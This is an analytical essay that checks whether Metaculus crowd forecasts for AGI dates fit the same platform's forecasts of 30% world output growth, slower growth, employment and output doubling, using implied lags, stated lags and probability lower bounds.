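# Do crowd forecasts of economic change fit the same platforms' AGI dates?

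## The forecast questions and what consistency between them requires

Forecasting platforms ask many people to estimate the probabilities of future events, and publish a combined figure for each question. One of the events that draws the most attention is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can handle the range of intellectual tasks a person can. The same platforms also carry forecasts of economic change, including when world output might start to grow at many times its usual speed, how many people will have jobs, and how high unemployment will go. Different people often answer these separate questions, and nobody has to make the answers agree.

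A platform's forecasts for AGI and for rapid economic growth can be decades apart. *Economic Impacts of Artificial General Intelligence*, an entry in an essay contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports the platform's forecasts as of 28 February 2022. The crowd's median date for a general AI system was 2055, and its median date for the first year of 30% growth in world output was 2127. Perhaps the forecasters expected growth to reach 30% only 72 years after AGI. Perhaps they never considered the two dates together, or perhaps the difference between the medians is a poor measure of what they believed. Telling these explanations apart requires checking what the questions cover and which combinations of answers are consistent with a single set of beliefs.

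### How Metaculus produces a forecast

Anyone can sign up to Metaculus and forecast. Forecasters enter a probability for a yes-or-no question and a probability distribution over dates for a date question. Metaculus then publishes a community prediction, which it describes as a median of users' forecasts weighted by recency, designed to respond to big changes of opinion without being moved much by a few outliers. For date questions, readers see the median and the interquartile range (the 25th to the 75th percentile).

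Many date questions also have an open upper bound, so that forecasters can put probability on the event happening after the last date on the scale. Any probability that the event will never happen has to go there too. In a February 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), the scale ended in December 2199 and the crowd had placed 1.7% of its probability beyond that date.

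The community prediction can move without anyone changing their mind. In Metaculus's example, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community prediction is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the community prediction drops to 50%. A withdrawal hardly matters with hundreds of forecasters, but some of the questions about life after AGI have only a few dozen.

In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares in an outcome, and the price serves as the probability. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, and Manifold uses a play currency. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that forecasters on Metaculus stake nothing and compete for medals, tournament prizes and places on accuracy leaderboards. A market trader who spots two prices that cannot both be right can, in principle, buy one contract, sell the other, and profit whichever price was wrong. Such trades pull the prices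 towards agreement. Forecasters cannot do this on Metaculus, which scores each question separately. Even where only one of several outcomes can happen, the community medians do not have to add up to 100%. A forecaster who thinks the AGI date and the growth date clash can only change their own forecast on the one they think is off.

### What counts as AGI on Metaculus

Metaculus runs two main questions on the date of AGI, with different bars.

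The easier one concerns what the platform now calls "weakly general AI". Its original text, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, lists four things that a single system must do:

- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell machine from human in conversation, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize for chatbots;
- score 90% or more on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences where working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense;
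- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

From here on, "AGI date" refers to the harder question, on the "first general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* mirrors it with the criteria in full. The Turing test now lasts two hours, and participants can send images and audio as well as text. It is adversarial, so the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine. The system must also be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from instructions written for people. It must average 90% on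 a question-and-answer test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that covers many fields of expertise, and solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming tasks, counting only its first answer to each.

The mirror also lists a minimum of 75% on every subject in the question-and-answer test. The copy of the Metaculus page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, from 26 February 2026, lists only the 90% average, so Metaculus seems to have eased this criterion at some point. The change probably moves the predicted date very little, but forecasts from different years may have had slightly different targets.

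Both questions require a "unified" system, one that can, for instance, explain its reasoning on an exam question. A developer cannot meet this requirement by simply combining four specialised programs. A demonstration or a confident, credible statement from the developers can settle either question. A majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing can also settle the general question. In every case, the date that counts is the day someone first describes the system's capabilities in public, in a talk, a paper or a press release.

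Neither list includes an economic criterion. One demonstration is enough for the Turing test and the model car. The system can cost any amount to run, and nobody outside the laboratory needs to be able to use it. It also doesn't have to be able to do anyone's job, since a two-hour conversation and an interview-sized coding problem demand much less than running a project for six months. A laboratory could meet every criterion with a machine that costs more per hour than the engineer it imitates, and the AGI date would still be the day the laboratory announced the result. Any fall in price, construction of robots and data centers, or reorganisation of firms would come afterwards and count towards the lag.

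Large economic effects could also, in principle, begin before the AGI date, because a system that did most office work but failed the model car task would not qualify as AGI.

Other forecasters have used definitions of AGI that include its economic effects. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, reports a survey from the winter of 2022–23 that defined AGI as a world where "cheap AI systems are fully substitutable for human labor", or some comparably profound transformation. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in earlier tournaments) gave that a 13% chance by 2070. In the tournament that had just ended, a smaller group of superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for AI meeting a list of benchmarks much like Metaculus's, without the model car. The comparison is rough because the two groups were not identical, but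 a better-than-even chance by 2070 on one definition and 13% on the other suggests that many of these people could imagine AI meeting the benchmarks without human labor becoming replaceable.

### Measures of economic change and their links to AGI

The broadest economic measure is world output, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. Explosive growth here means a year in which output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound from a slump does not count. According to the Metaculus essay, annual world growth peaked at 6.6% in the six decades before 2022. At 30% a year, the world economy would double in under three years, compared with about twenty at its average pace over the past century.

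The other two measures concern work. The employment-to-population ratio is the share of the working-age population that has a job. The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force (people working or looking for work) that has no job. If a translator loses her job to software and stops looking for another, the employment ratio falls, but she doesn't count as unemployed because she has left the labor force. AI could therefore shrink the workforce considerably while barely changing the unemployment rate.

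There are three ways to connect such measures to AGI, and the Metaculus essay has an example of each from February 2022. The implied lag is the median date of the economic milestone minus the median AGI date, with the two dates taken from separate questions. In the essay's example, it was 72 years. The stated lag is forecasters' direct estimate of the interval. Metaculus had asked how many years would separate AGI from 25% growth if both happened, and the median answer was 3.6 years. A conditional forecast gives the chance of the economic event, or its size, assuming AGI has arrived. The crowd gave a 67% chance that 30% growth would come within 15 years of human-level AI.

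Metaculus also has a series of conditional questions about the world "five years after AGI", including questions on world growth and the US employment-to-population ratio. Its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* forecasts US employment and other labor measures for 2027, 2030 and 2035. These forecasts are not conditional on AGI, so they average over futures with and without it.

### Why a difference of medians is not a median difference

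An implied lag of 72 years and a stated lag of 3.6 years, from the same platform on the same day, can be consistent even though they seem contradictory, as a toy case shows.

Suppose everyone knows that AGI will arrive in 2035. Explosive growth follows exactly three years later with probability q and otherwise never happens.

| | q = 0.6 | q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of explosive growth | 2038 | never |
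| Implied lag | 3 years | infinite |
| Stated lag, if both happen | 3 years | 3 years |
| Chance of growth within 3 years of AGI | 60% | 40% |

When q is 0.6, more than half of the probability is on 2038, so the median is 2038. When q is 0.4, more than half is on "never", so the median is "never". The implied lag goes from three years to infinity only because the forecasters are more doubtful that growth will follow AGI, even though they haven't changed their view of how fast it would follow if it did.

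Real forecasts spread the AGI date over many years, so the implied lag lengthens gradually instead of jumping. If growth comes three years after AGI with probability q and never otherwise, the chance of growth by year t is q times the chance of AGI by year t − 3. The chance of growth therefore reaches 50% when the chance of AGI by t − 3 reaches 0.5/q. If q is two thirds, 0.5/q is 75%, so the median growth date falls three years after the 75th percentile of the AGI date. Metaculus's AGI median was November 2030 and its 75th percentile was October 2036 in an undated copy of its question list, apparently from around the middle of 2026. Forecasters who held those beliefs about AGI, and who saw a two-thirds chance that growth would follow three years later and otherwise never, would produce an implied lag of almost nine years. As q falls towards one half, the lag grows without limit.

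Subtracting the median AGI date from the median growth date can give the wrong median lag, even when growth is certain to come. For example, a forecaster might consider three futures equally likely: AGI in 2030 and explosive growth in 2060, AGI in 2040 and growth in 2041, or AGI in 2050 and growth in 2051. The median dates are 2040 for AGI and 2051 for growth, which are eleven years apart, but the median lag is one year because growth follows AGI by one year in two of the three futures. Subtracting mean dates does give the mean lag, but means can't be used here because any chance of "never" makes the mean date infinite.

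### A lower bound on the growth forecast

A better test works with probabilities instead of median dates. Pick a year t and a window of k years. If AGI has arrived by year t − k, and growth comes within k years of AGI, then growth must have come by year t. That is one route to growth by year t, and there may be others, so the total chance cannot be smaller than the chance of this route:

P(growth by t) ≥ P(AGI by t − k) × P(growth within k years of AGI)

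Suppose a crowd gives AGI by 2040 a 70% chance and, if that happens, gives growth a 50% chance of following within ten years. Its forecast for growth by 2050 should then be at least 35%. If it forecasts 10%, the three forecasts are incoherent, meaning that no single probability distribution could produce all of them. A forecast of 40% would be consistent with the other two, because 35% is only a minimum. Growth by 2050 could also come from something other than AGI, or more than ten years after an early AGI. Failing this test is therefore more informative than passing it, which is only weak evidence of coherence.

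The Metaculus essay contains an early form of this calculation. It multiplies the 75% chance of a general AI system by 2090 and the 67% chance of 30% growth within 15 years of its arrival, which gives about a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2105. The essay treats 2105 as the median date implied by these forecasts, only about two decades before the growth question's own median of 2127. Strictly, the product is a lower bound, so the implied median is 2105 or earlier. Even so, most of the apparent conflict disappears. The growth question's probability of growth by 2105 was below 50%, compared with about 50% from the product, so the discrepancy could be a few percentage points.

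The test rests on two assumptions. The first is that all the questions refer to the same kind of AI. In the essay's calculation, the 67% came from a question with its own definition of human-level AI, which the author judged strict enough to stand in for the general AI question. If people answering the conditional question have a more capable system in mind than the one in the AGI date question, the product will be too high, and the forecasts can appear to contradict each other when they don't. This is a real concern for Metaculus, because its AGI criteria have little to do with the economy. Someone asked whether growth will follow AGI may well picture millions of cheap digital workers rather than a system that meets those criteria, such as the model car task.

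The second assumption is that the chance of growth within k years does not depend on when AGI arrives. It might, because fewer robots and data centers would be available in 2028 than in 2060. A forecaster who believes this matters will give early AGI a lower chance of rapid growth than the overall figure.

It is possible to drop this second assumption and accept a lower floor. Call the overall chance of growth within k years of AGI c. The futures in which AGI comes and growth fails to follow in time then have a total probability of at most 1 − c. In the worst case all of them are futures in which AGI came early, which leaves:

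P(growth by t) ≥ P(AGI by t − k) + c − 1

With the 2022 figures, this gives 0.75 + 0.67 − 1, or 42% by 2105. A median of 2127 is compatible with that, so any remaining contradiction in those forecasts depended on the assumption about timing. The two floors converge as the chance of AGI by t − k approaches 100%, so the simpler product is most reliable for years by which nearly everyone expects AGI to have arrived.

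The bound also helps when forecasts look inconsistent from their medians alone. According to the Metaculus essay, the 2022 crowd expected weak AGI in 2042 and superintelligence, AI more capable than the best humans, 6 to 14 months later, while its median for a general AI system was 2055. The author called these forecasts "pretty inconsistent" because a superintelligence would also meet the criteria for general AI. They may have been, but a 50% chance of weak AGI by 2042 and a 75% chance that superintelligence follows within about six years together imply only that superintelligence has at least a 37.5% chance of arriving by 2048. A general AI forecast with a 2055 median could have given any probability up to 50% for 2048.

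### Evidence that forecasters treat the questions as unrelated

A broken lower bound is much better evidence that the forecasts are inconsistent than a wide implied lag, provided the gap is too large for mismatched definitions or the timing assumption to explain. A wide lag is not enough to show inconsistency, because doubt about explosive growth can produce one by itself.

Changes in the forecasts over time are a second kind of evidence. If the whole AGI forecast moves ten years earlier and the chance of explosive growth given AGI stays the same, the lower bound on the growth forecast also moves ten years earlier. A growth forecast that was well above its lower bound could stay the same and still be consistent, but forecasters who thought AGI was the likely cause of explosive growth would normally change it. If the growth forecast stays the same through several large shifts in the AGI date,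 they probably aren't connecting the two.

The AGI date can reasonably move forward while the growth date stays put if forecasters have decided that the benchmarks are easier than they thought. They should then also conclude that passing the benchmarks means less for the economy, which lowers the conditional chance of rapid growth after AGI. A static growth forecast is therefore evidence of inconsistency only if the conditional forecast has not fallen. The level of the conditional forecast matters too. A crowd that gives a 67% chance of 30% growth within 15 years of human-level AI, when no year in the previous sixty had reached 7%, plainly thinks the two are connected, at least when asked in that form.

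The reasoning so far treats the crowd as one person, but a crowd's combined forecasts can break the bound even when each member's forecasts respect it. Suppose three forecasters expect explosive growth only as a result of AGI, and only within ten years of it. The first gives AGI by 2040 a 90% chance and growth after AGI a 10% chance. The second gives 10% and 90%, and the third gives 80% to both. Their chances of growth by 2050 must then be at least 9%, 9% and 64%. If each forecasts exactly that minimum, the medians are 80% for AGI, 80% for growth after AGI and 9% for growth by 2050, which is below the floor of 64% (80% of 80%). Averages also break the bound, but by less, with 27% for growth by 2050 against a floor of 36%.

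The group of forecasters also differs from one Metaculus question to the next. The same undated copy of its question list shows about 1,900 forecasters on the AGI date, 35 on world growth five years after AGI and 28 on US employment five years after AGI. Giving recent forecasts more weight does little for a question that hardly anyone returns to. Its median will stay roughly where the last forecasters left it, however far the AGI date moves, and a chart would look the same if forecasters had carefully concluded that AGI makes no difference.

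## Metaculus dates for AGI and for 30% world growth

Metaculus opened its questions on the AGI date and on 30% world growth a week apart in August 2020. By late October 2025, about 1,800 people had forecast the AGI date, but only 114 had answered Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020). The implied lag between AGI and 30% growth is therefore the difference between a large crowd's median and a small crowd's median.

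### The implied lag from 2022 to 2026

Saved copies of Metaculus pages give forecasts of both dates at five points in time, but the two forecasts in a pair are not always from the same day. The February 2022 pair, in the Metaculus essay on AGI and the economy, is from a single day. The autumn 2024 pair is about three months apart. The page for Barnett's related question, *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*, listed a growth date of 31 March 2051 in about mid-September. The nearest dated AGI forecast is from 22 December, when Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* had a median of 1 January 2032. Another copy of that page, with 16 fewer forecasters and so presumably a little older, had 29 November 2031, which would barely change the lag between the AGI and growth dates.

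The sources for the early 2025 pair are the least closely matched. The AGI date comes from a copy of a Metaculus page dated 22 February, and the growth date appeared beside Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) in a copy stored on 4 July.

The AGI and growth dates can both be taken from pages as they stood on 30 October 2025. Anthony (2020) posed the easier of the two AGI questions in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and that question's page also showed the AGI date. A Metaculus copy of Barnett's page has the growth date. Longterm Wiki holds copies with both dates for 26 February 2026.

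| Date of the copies | AGI date | Transformative AI | First year of 30% growth | Implied lag, AGI to 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2022 | 2055 | not yet asked | 2127 | 72 years |
| September to December 2024 | January 2032 | – | March 2051 | 19 years |
| February to July 2025 | April 2030 | June 2037 | October 2050 | 20½ years |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | May 2042 | January 2055 | 21½ years |
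| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | May 2040 | October 2059 | 26½ years |
| June 2026 | February 2033 | June 2039 | – | – |
| Later in 2026 | November 2030 | – | – | – |

No growth date is available after February 2026. The AGI date was still February 2033 in a Metaculus copy of 20 June 2026, but it was 8 November 2030 in the undated Metaculus question list. The list must be later, because the AGI question had 670 comments there and 654 in June. If the growth date had stayed at October 2059, the implied lag between AGI and 30% growth would have reached 29 years, but the growth date may well have moved too.

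Between early 2022 and autumn 2024, the lag between the AGI date and the growth date fell from 72 years to 19, because the growth date moved 76 years earlier and the AGI date only 23. The world economy grew at an ordinary pace throughout, so forecasters who ignored AI would have had little reason to change the growth date so much. This was the largest shift in the AGI date in the record, and the accompanying change in the growth date is evidence against the idea that forecasters treat the two subjects separately.

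Part of the 76 years comes from how slowly the forecast probability of explosive growth used to rise over time. In February 2022 the crowd gave a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2127 and 67% by 2199, so adding one percentage point of probability would have moved the median date about four years earlier. But forecasters also came to see explosive growth as more likely. When Metaculus asked in 2022 about the highest annual growth rate the world would see before 2100, they gave only a 30% chance that it would reach 30%. By October 2025 they gave a 50% chance of a year with 30% growth by January 2055.

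The moves since 2024 are smaller and harder to interpret. In early 2025 the AGI date moved earlier by 21 months and the growth date by five months. By October both had moved later, AGI by about three years and growth by about four. Over the following winter the AGI date moved earlier by two months, while the growth date moved later by nearly five years and its lower quartile went from December 2035 to August 2038.

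Forecasters could have decided that a system meeting the AGI criteria would do less for the economy than they had thought, but a few people revising their forecasts could also have caused the change. The growth question had 114 forecasters in both October and February. In the October forecast, the cumulative probability of 30% growth rose by about 1.3 percentage points a year between the lower quartile and the median, and by about 0.4 points a year between the median and the upper quartile. At those rates, a delay of nearly five years in the median means that the probability of such growth by January 2055 fell by only two to six points.

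### The gap at each quartile

A single lag in years hides how much the distance between the two forecasts varies. In late October 2025 the quartiles were as follows.

| | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| Transformative AI | April 2031 | May 2042 | January 2069 |
| First year of 30% growth | December 2035 | January 2055 | 2123 |
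| Growth minus AGI | 7 years | 21½ years | about 78 years |

The gap in the bottom row grows from seven years in the first column to nearly eighty in the last, whereas it would be about 20 years in every column if the crowd expected growth to follow AGI after a fixed delay of two decades. Doubt about whether growth will follow at all would widen the gap, because each increase in the probability of growth would then require a larger increase in the probability of AGI. A very uncertain delay would also widen it, with growth following within a few years in some futures and after most of a century in others. The quartiles can't distinguish between these two explanations. Metaculus also asked forecasters directly about the interval, assuming that both events happen. Their median on the same day was 3.4 years, which favours doubt about whether growth will follow.

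### Where transformative AI fits

Metaculus added its question on "transformative AI" in November 2023. The phrase usually refers to AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Longterm Wiki summarises the question's definition as AI that could speed up science and technology enough to fit decades of progress into years. This is a paraphrase, and small differences in the resolution rule could matter a good deal. On that reading, transformative AI has to do more than pass the AGI tests, but no jump in output has to appear in national statistics.

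The crowd's date for transformative AI should therefore fall between its dates for AGI and 30% growth, and it does. In October 2025 it was nine years after the AGI date and nearly thirteen years before the growth date. These gaps between medians don't show that AI would take nine years to become useful and another thirteen to raise output, for the reasons that apply to any implied lag. The middle position suggests that forecasters doubt both that a system meeting the AGI criteria would transform science and that AI able to transform science would produce 30% growth. If they doubted only the second, the transformative AI date would be close to the AGI date.

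The recent lengthening of the implied lag between AGI and explosive growth comes entirely from its later part, from transformative AI to explosive growth. That part was about 13 years in both 2025 pairs and rose to more than 19 in February 2026. The earlier part, from AGI to transformative AI, was about seven years in the first half of 2025, nine in October, seven in February 2026 and just over six in June, when Metaculus' *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%, how many* listed a transformative AI date of June 2039. Each time the AGI date moved, the transformative AI date moved in the same direction.

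These comparisons are rough because this crowd is small as well. Its median was June 2037 with 155 forecasters and February 2039 in another Metaculus copy with 156, while the growth date beside it stayed at October 2050. One new forecaster could move the median by 20 months only if very few forecasts were near the middle, so some of the others had probably revised theirs. With 161 forecasters, the Metaculus date was November 2039.

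### Forecasts of slower growth

The lag may be long only because 30% is an extreme threshold. The crowd may expect AGI to raise world growth to 6%, then 10%, then 20%, before it reaches 30%. If so, the forecast date for a lower threshold should fall much sooner after AGI.

Crowd forecasts of economic change don't fit the same platforms' AGI dates. Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020) had a median of December 2052 in a copy from June 2025. That is two years later than the forecast from around the same time for the first year of 30% growth, and roughly twenty years after the AGI date, whether one uses the forecast from February 2025 or the one from October.

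The forecast date for 30% growth can fall before the date for a decade averaging over 6% if the acceleration is sudden. Nine years of 3% growth and one of 30% average only 5.4% a year. A second year of 30% raises the average to about 8%, so the 6% decade would be complete about a year after the first 30% year. In 2022 the two dates were also close together, according to the Metaculus essay, but the 6% milestone was a little ahead of the 30% year. The essay interpreted the closeness as a sign that forecasters expected a sudden surge. A slow climb would produce the 6% decade first, probably by many years.

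Other questions support this less clearly. In a copy of 18 September 2025, Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) stood at 61%. Doubling in eight years takes growth of 9% a year, and doubling in two takes 41%, so these 45 forecasters leaned towards a gradual build-up. On a similar question, 222 forecasters gave a 57% chance that output would double over four years before it first doubled in one. Someone with those beliefs would usually expect the 6% decade to come before the 30% year. The 36 people who forecast the 6% date may have had different expectations, or may have picked a date near the middle of the century for any question that sounded like it was about an AI boom.

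The same 36 forecasters gave a 20% chance that the world would not have a decade of 6% growth by 2170. In February 2025, forecasters on the AGI question had put 1.7% of their probability beyond 2199, so 3% is a generous allowance for no AGI by 2170. Together, the two forecasts imply at least a 17% chance that AGI will have arrived by 2170 but the world will not have had a decade of 6% growth. This estimate combines two different crowds, but it doesn't depend on a difference between medians, and it is direct evidence of doubt that AGI would bring even moderately fast growth.

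The Metaculus essay suggests three reasons for such doubt. AGI might cost too much to copy in large numbers, an AI system with the wrong goals might cause a disaster that damages the economy, or very fast growth might be too hard to achieve even with superintelligent help. The second can be roughly checked. A comment under *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post about that forecasting group's AGI forecasts, recommends a Metaculus question on the first year in which world energy use exceeds 130% of its level in every earlier year. The commenter reasons that AI that had overpowered humanity might use enormous amounts of energy while measured output collapsed.

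If many forecasters expected that outcome, their date for the energy milestone should be earlier than their date for the output milestone, or at least close to it. In the autumn of 2025, the Metaculus date for the energy milestone was August 2073, 18 years after the output date. This comparison gives no sign that disaster explains much of the gap, but it cannot rule out disaster as a reason for doubt, because only 40 people had answered and forecasters may expect an AI economy to get more value from each unit of energy.

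### Growth forecasts checked against each other

Metaculus's date for 30% growth would be a weak basis for estimating any lag between AGI and that growth if the site's other growth forecasts contradicted it. Kiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asked for the chance of such a doubling before 2050. Doubling in four years takes average growth of about 19% a year. A single year of 30% isn't enough, because the other three would have to average over 15%. But a world that reaches 30% will probably also grow fast in the years on either side, so the two events should have broadly similar probabilities.

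In autumn 2024, two crowd forecasts of world economic growth did not fit each other well. The median date for a year of 30% growth was March 2051, which implies just under a 50% chance of such a year before 2050. The forecast chance of a four-year doubling of world output by 2050 was 34%. For both to be right, nearly a third of the futures with a 30% year before 2050 would have to lack a completed doubling by then. That could happen if many of those years came in the late 2040s, or if growth spiked and fell back, but these cases seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

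A year later, the two forecasts agreed. On 27 October 2025 the doubling forecast was 43%. If the growth question's probability rises evenly between its lower quartile in December 2035 and its median in January 2055, it also reaches 43% by the end of 2049. The forecasts had moved in opposite directions, with the doubling forecast up nine points and the growth date almost four years later. Neither crowd seems to have been adjusting its forecast to match the other's. The doubling forecast fell to 40% by 4 June 2026.

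That crowd is also deeply split. In the Metaculus copy of 22 December 2024, which had 91 forecasters, about a quarter of the weighted forecasts put the chance of a doubling at 5% or less, and another quarter put it at 50% or more. The median of 34% therefore describes hardly anyone's view, and a modest change in who is active can shift it a lot.

Two forecasts of the level of world output disagree more plainly. Metaculus' *What will real Gross World Product be in 2047* (2020) had an upper quartile of 1,115 trillion dollars in January 2025, so its 52 forecasters gave output of more than one quadrillion (1,000 trillion) dollars in 2047 a chance of over 25%. In December 2024, the 38 people forecasting on Metaculus' *When will Gross World Product exceed 1 quadrillion USD?* did not give passing that level a 25% chance until September 2056. The two forecasts are inconsistent if they use the same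 dollars. The 2047 figure is in 2020 dollars, and if the other question counts current dollars, inflation would bring its date forward and make the conflict worse. The second group's probability for 2047 could be anywhere below 25%, so the size of the disagreement is unclear, and it might be no more than a few percentage points.

The largest conflict involves economist Bryan Caplan's bet that no year before 2043 will bring world output above 130% of its previous peak. The growth question uses the same threshold, so the two forecasts should be fully consistent. On 21 December 2024, 37 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet that real gross world product* gave him an 85% chance, with an interquartile range of 75% to 92%. That leaves a 15% chance of a year with 30% growth before 2043. A comparison with the growth question in the same season is inconclusive, because only its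 median is available and a median of 2051 is compatible with a 15% chance by 2043.

The comparison is much firmer by autumn 2025. Metaculus forecasters, now 43 of them, still gave Caplan an 85% chance of winning his bet, which implies a 15% chance of explosive growth by the end of 2042. On the growth question, forecasters gave a 25% chance of explosive growth by December 2035. Their chance for the end of 2042 must be at least as high, and is about 34% if probability rises evenly towards the median. The two forecasts are therefore inconsistent, by at least ten points and more likely by nearly twenty.

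Differences in the resolution rules do not explain a gap of that size. Metaculus resolves its Caplan questions by his public statements, according to a mirror of a companion question, *Will Bryan Caplan win bet that global temperature will not rise*. A dispute over the data could therefore count as a win for him even if the growth question resolved the other way, but a forecaster would have to think such a dispute very likely for it to account for ten points.

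The form of the question may matter more. Someone forecasting a date spreads probability over well over a century, and if they draw a smooth curve with its middle in the 2050s, they will put a fair amount on the 2030s without considering that decade. When Metaculus asks whether world output will jump by 30% before 2043, the same person has to consider a specific, very strange event in the near future, and may give it a much lower chance. Forecasters may also lean towards Caplan's side of the bet if they know his record.

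The crowds differ too, and a growth forecast that nobody has revised since 2023 still reflects what its author thought about AGI in 2023.

The Caplan forecast also affects the implied lag. If forecasters' beliefs are closer to 15% by 2043 than to 34%, the growth date should probably be well after 2055, and the 21½-year lag implied in October 2025 was too short.

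## Metaculus questions that ask for the lag between AGI and fast growth

An implied lag depends on both how long forecasters think explosive growth would take to follow AGI and how likely they think it is to follow at all. On one Metaculus question, forecasters estimate the number of years between AGI and the first year of 25% growth in world output. On another, they give the chance of a year of 30% growth within 15 years of human-level AI. Both questions have few forecasters, but their answers can be combined with the AGI forecast to get a rough estimate of what the growth date should be.

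### The stated lag

The scale on Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021) runs from 50 years before AGI to 50 years after, and allows answers beyond either end. Forecasters answer on the assumption that both AGI and the growth year happen, so someone who gives explosive growth a 10% chance can still answer "two years".

| Date of the copy | Median lag (years) | Interquartile range | Forecasters |
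|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 3.6 | all after AGI | – |
| September to October 2024 | 3.43 | – | – |
| December 2024 | 3.45 | −2.2 to 13.8 | 62 |
| January 2025 | 3.96 | −1.9 to 14.8 | 63 |
| First half of 2025 | 4.16 | – | – |
| Around mid-2025 | 3.52 | – | – |
| Late October 2025 | 3.36 | −1.6 to 13.7 | 65 |
| 26 February 2026 | 4.07 | −1.2 to 16.4 | 66 |

A negative lag means that growth comes before AGI. The lower quartile in January 2025 was −1.9 years, so forecasters saw a 25% chance that the growth year would come at least 1.9 years before AGI. Linear interpolation between the lower quartile and the median gives a chance of about a third that it would come before AGI by any margin.

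In February 2022, the forecast gave less than a one-in-four chance that fast growth would start before AGI, since the whole interquartile range lay after AGI. The Metaculus essay concluded that forecasters were confident growth would come quickly if AGI caused it, and that they didn't expect massive growth to start before AGI existed. The second conclusion has since weakened, which seems odd at first sight because the AGI date has moved more than twenty years closer. That leaves less time for fusion power or nanotechnology, two of the other causes the essay considers, to set off a boom first.

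Progress in AI may explain the change. By 2024 it was easier to imagine systems that could take over much office work but still not build the model car. A boom driven by such systems would start before the AGI date even though AI had caused it. A more mundane explanation is that some forecasters drew a wide curve around a small positive number, and its left half extended below zero.

The far left of the forecast supports the duller explanation. In January 2025 forecasters gave a 4.9% chance that explosive growth would come more than 50 years before AGI. No year of such growth had happened yet, so AGI would have to arrive after 2075. A Metaculus copy of the AGI forecast from a few weeks earlier, with quartiles of July 2027 and April 2043, gave only about a 10% chance of AGI arriving that late, by interpolation. Taken literally, the two figures imply that if AGI arrives after 2075, there is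 about a 50% chance that explosive growth will have come more than 50 years earlier. Hardly anyone can believe that, so the 4.9% is more likely a by-product of broad curves, or of forecasts that people entered in 2021 and never revised.

### A stable belief or a neglected question

The median stated lag has stayed between 3.36 and 4.16 years in every copy, while the AGI date moved from 2055 to the early 2030s. A lag measured from AGI doesn't have to change when the AGI date does. Someone who thought in 2021 that a boom would start four years after AGI could leave the forecast alone until 2026 and still believe it. Date forecasts become outdated much faster, because forecasters have to enter a new one each time they change their minds about AGI.

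Neglect would produce the same flat line, though, and there are signs of it. Only four people joined the lag question between the Metaculus copy of December 2024 and the copy that Longterm Wiki stored in February 2026. The AGI question gained over 300 forecasters in the same period, and its crowd was by then more than 25 times larger. (Forecaster counts don't show how many earlier participants revised their answers, so the lag question may have been somewhat livelier than this suggests.)

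The small movements in the median look like noise. Between October 2025 and the Longterm Wiki copy of February 2026, the median rose from 3.36 to 4.07 years and the upper quartile from 13.7 to 16.4, with only one new forecaster and little change in the AGI date. A year earlier, the median had risen from 3.45 to 3.96 years, also with one new forecaster, and it later fell back.

The median's steadiness is therefore poor evidence that the 1,900 people forecasting AGI hold a settled view about the lag. Its level is more informative, because it stayed between three and five years despite the noise. This suggests that the people who did answer expect fast growth soon after AGI, if it comes at all. But they are far from certain that it would come so soon. In late October 2025 they put a quarter of the probability on lags longer than 13.7 years, and these long lags affect the forecast date for fast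 growth.

### The chance of 30% growth within 15 years

Barnett opened the other question in January 2020, before either date question existed. The forecast was 67% in February 2022 and 57% in a copy of the Metaculus page from September or October 2024. Metaculus reported 59% that December, with 166 forecasters. A later copy of the page, probably from 2025, shows 60% with 171 forecasters.

The chance fell ten points between 2022 and 2024, while the AGI date moved 23 years closer. Both changes can make sense together, because an earlier AGI would have fewer robots and data centers to use. Some forecasters may also have decided that human-level AI would be less impressive than they once imagined. Whatever the reason, the lower chance should have delayed the growth date and offset part of the effect of earlier AGI. Since 2024, the chance has moved by no more than three points.

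Forecasters disagree widely around the 60% figure. In December 2024, a quarter of the weighted forecasts were at 25% or below and another quarter were at 75% or above. By the time 171 people had answered, the lower quartile had risen to 36%, so some of the lowest forecasts had been raised or had lost weight. The average forecast in autumn 2024 was 51.7%, over five points below the median. Near 50%, a difference of a few points can move the growth date by decades.

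The question also has its own definition of human-level AI, and it refers to growth of at least 30% without requiring output to pass its previous peak. A world that lost half its output in a war and then rebuilt at 30% a year might count here, though not on the growth-date question. Few forecasters probably gave such cases much weight.

### The latest growth date that the other forecasts allow

The essay multiplies the 67% chance by the 75% chance of AGI by 2090, which gives about 50%. This is the minimum chance of fast growth by 2105, so the median growth date implied by those two forecasts can be no later than 2105. The growth question's own median was 2127, 22 years later.

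Those 22 years amount to a small disagreement in probability. If the crowd's probability rose as slowly before 2127 as it did afterwards, its chance of explosive growth by 2105 would have been about 45%, five points below the floor. The gap would be somewhat larger if the probability rose faster before 2127. If forecasters had given 61% instead of 67% for growth within 15 years of AGI, their 2127 date would have been consistent with the floor. This last calculation uses an interpolated value for AGI by 2112.

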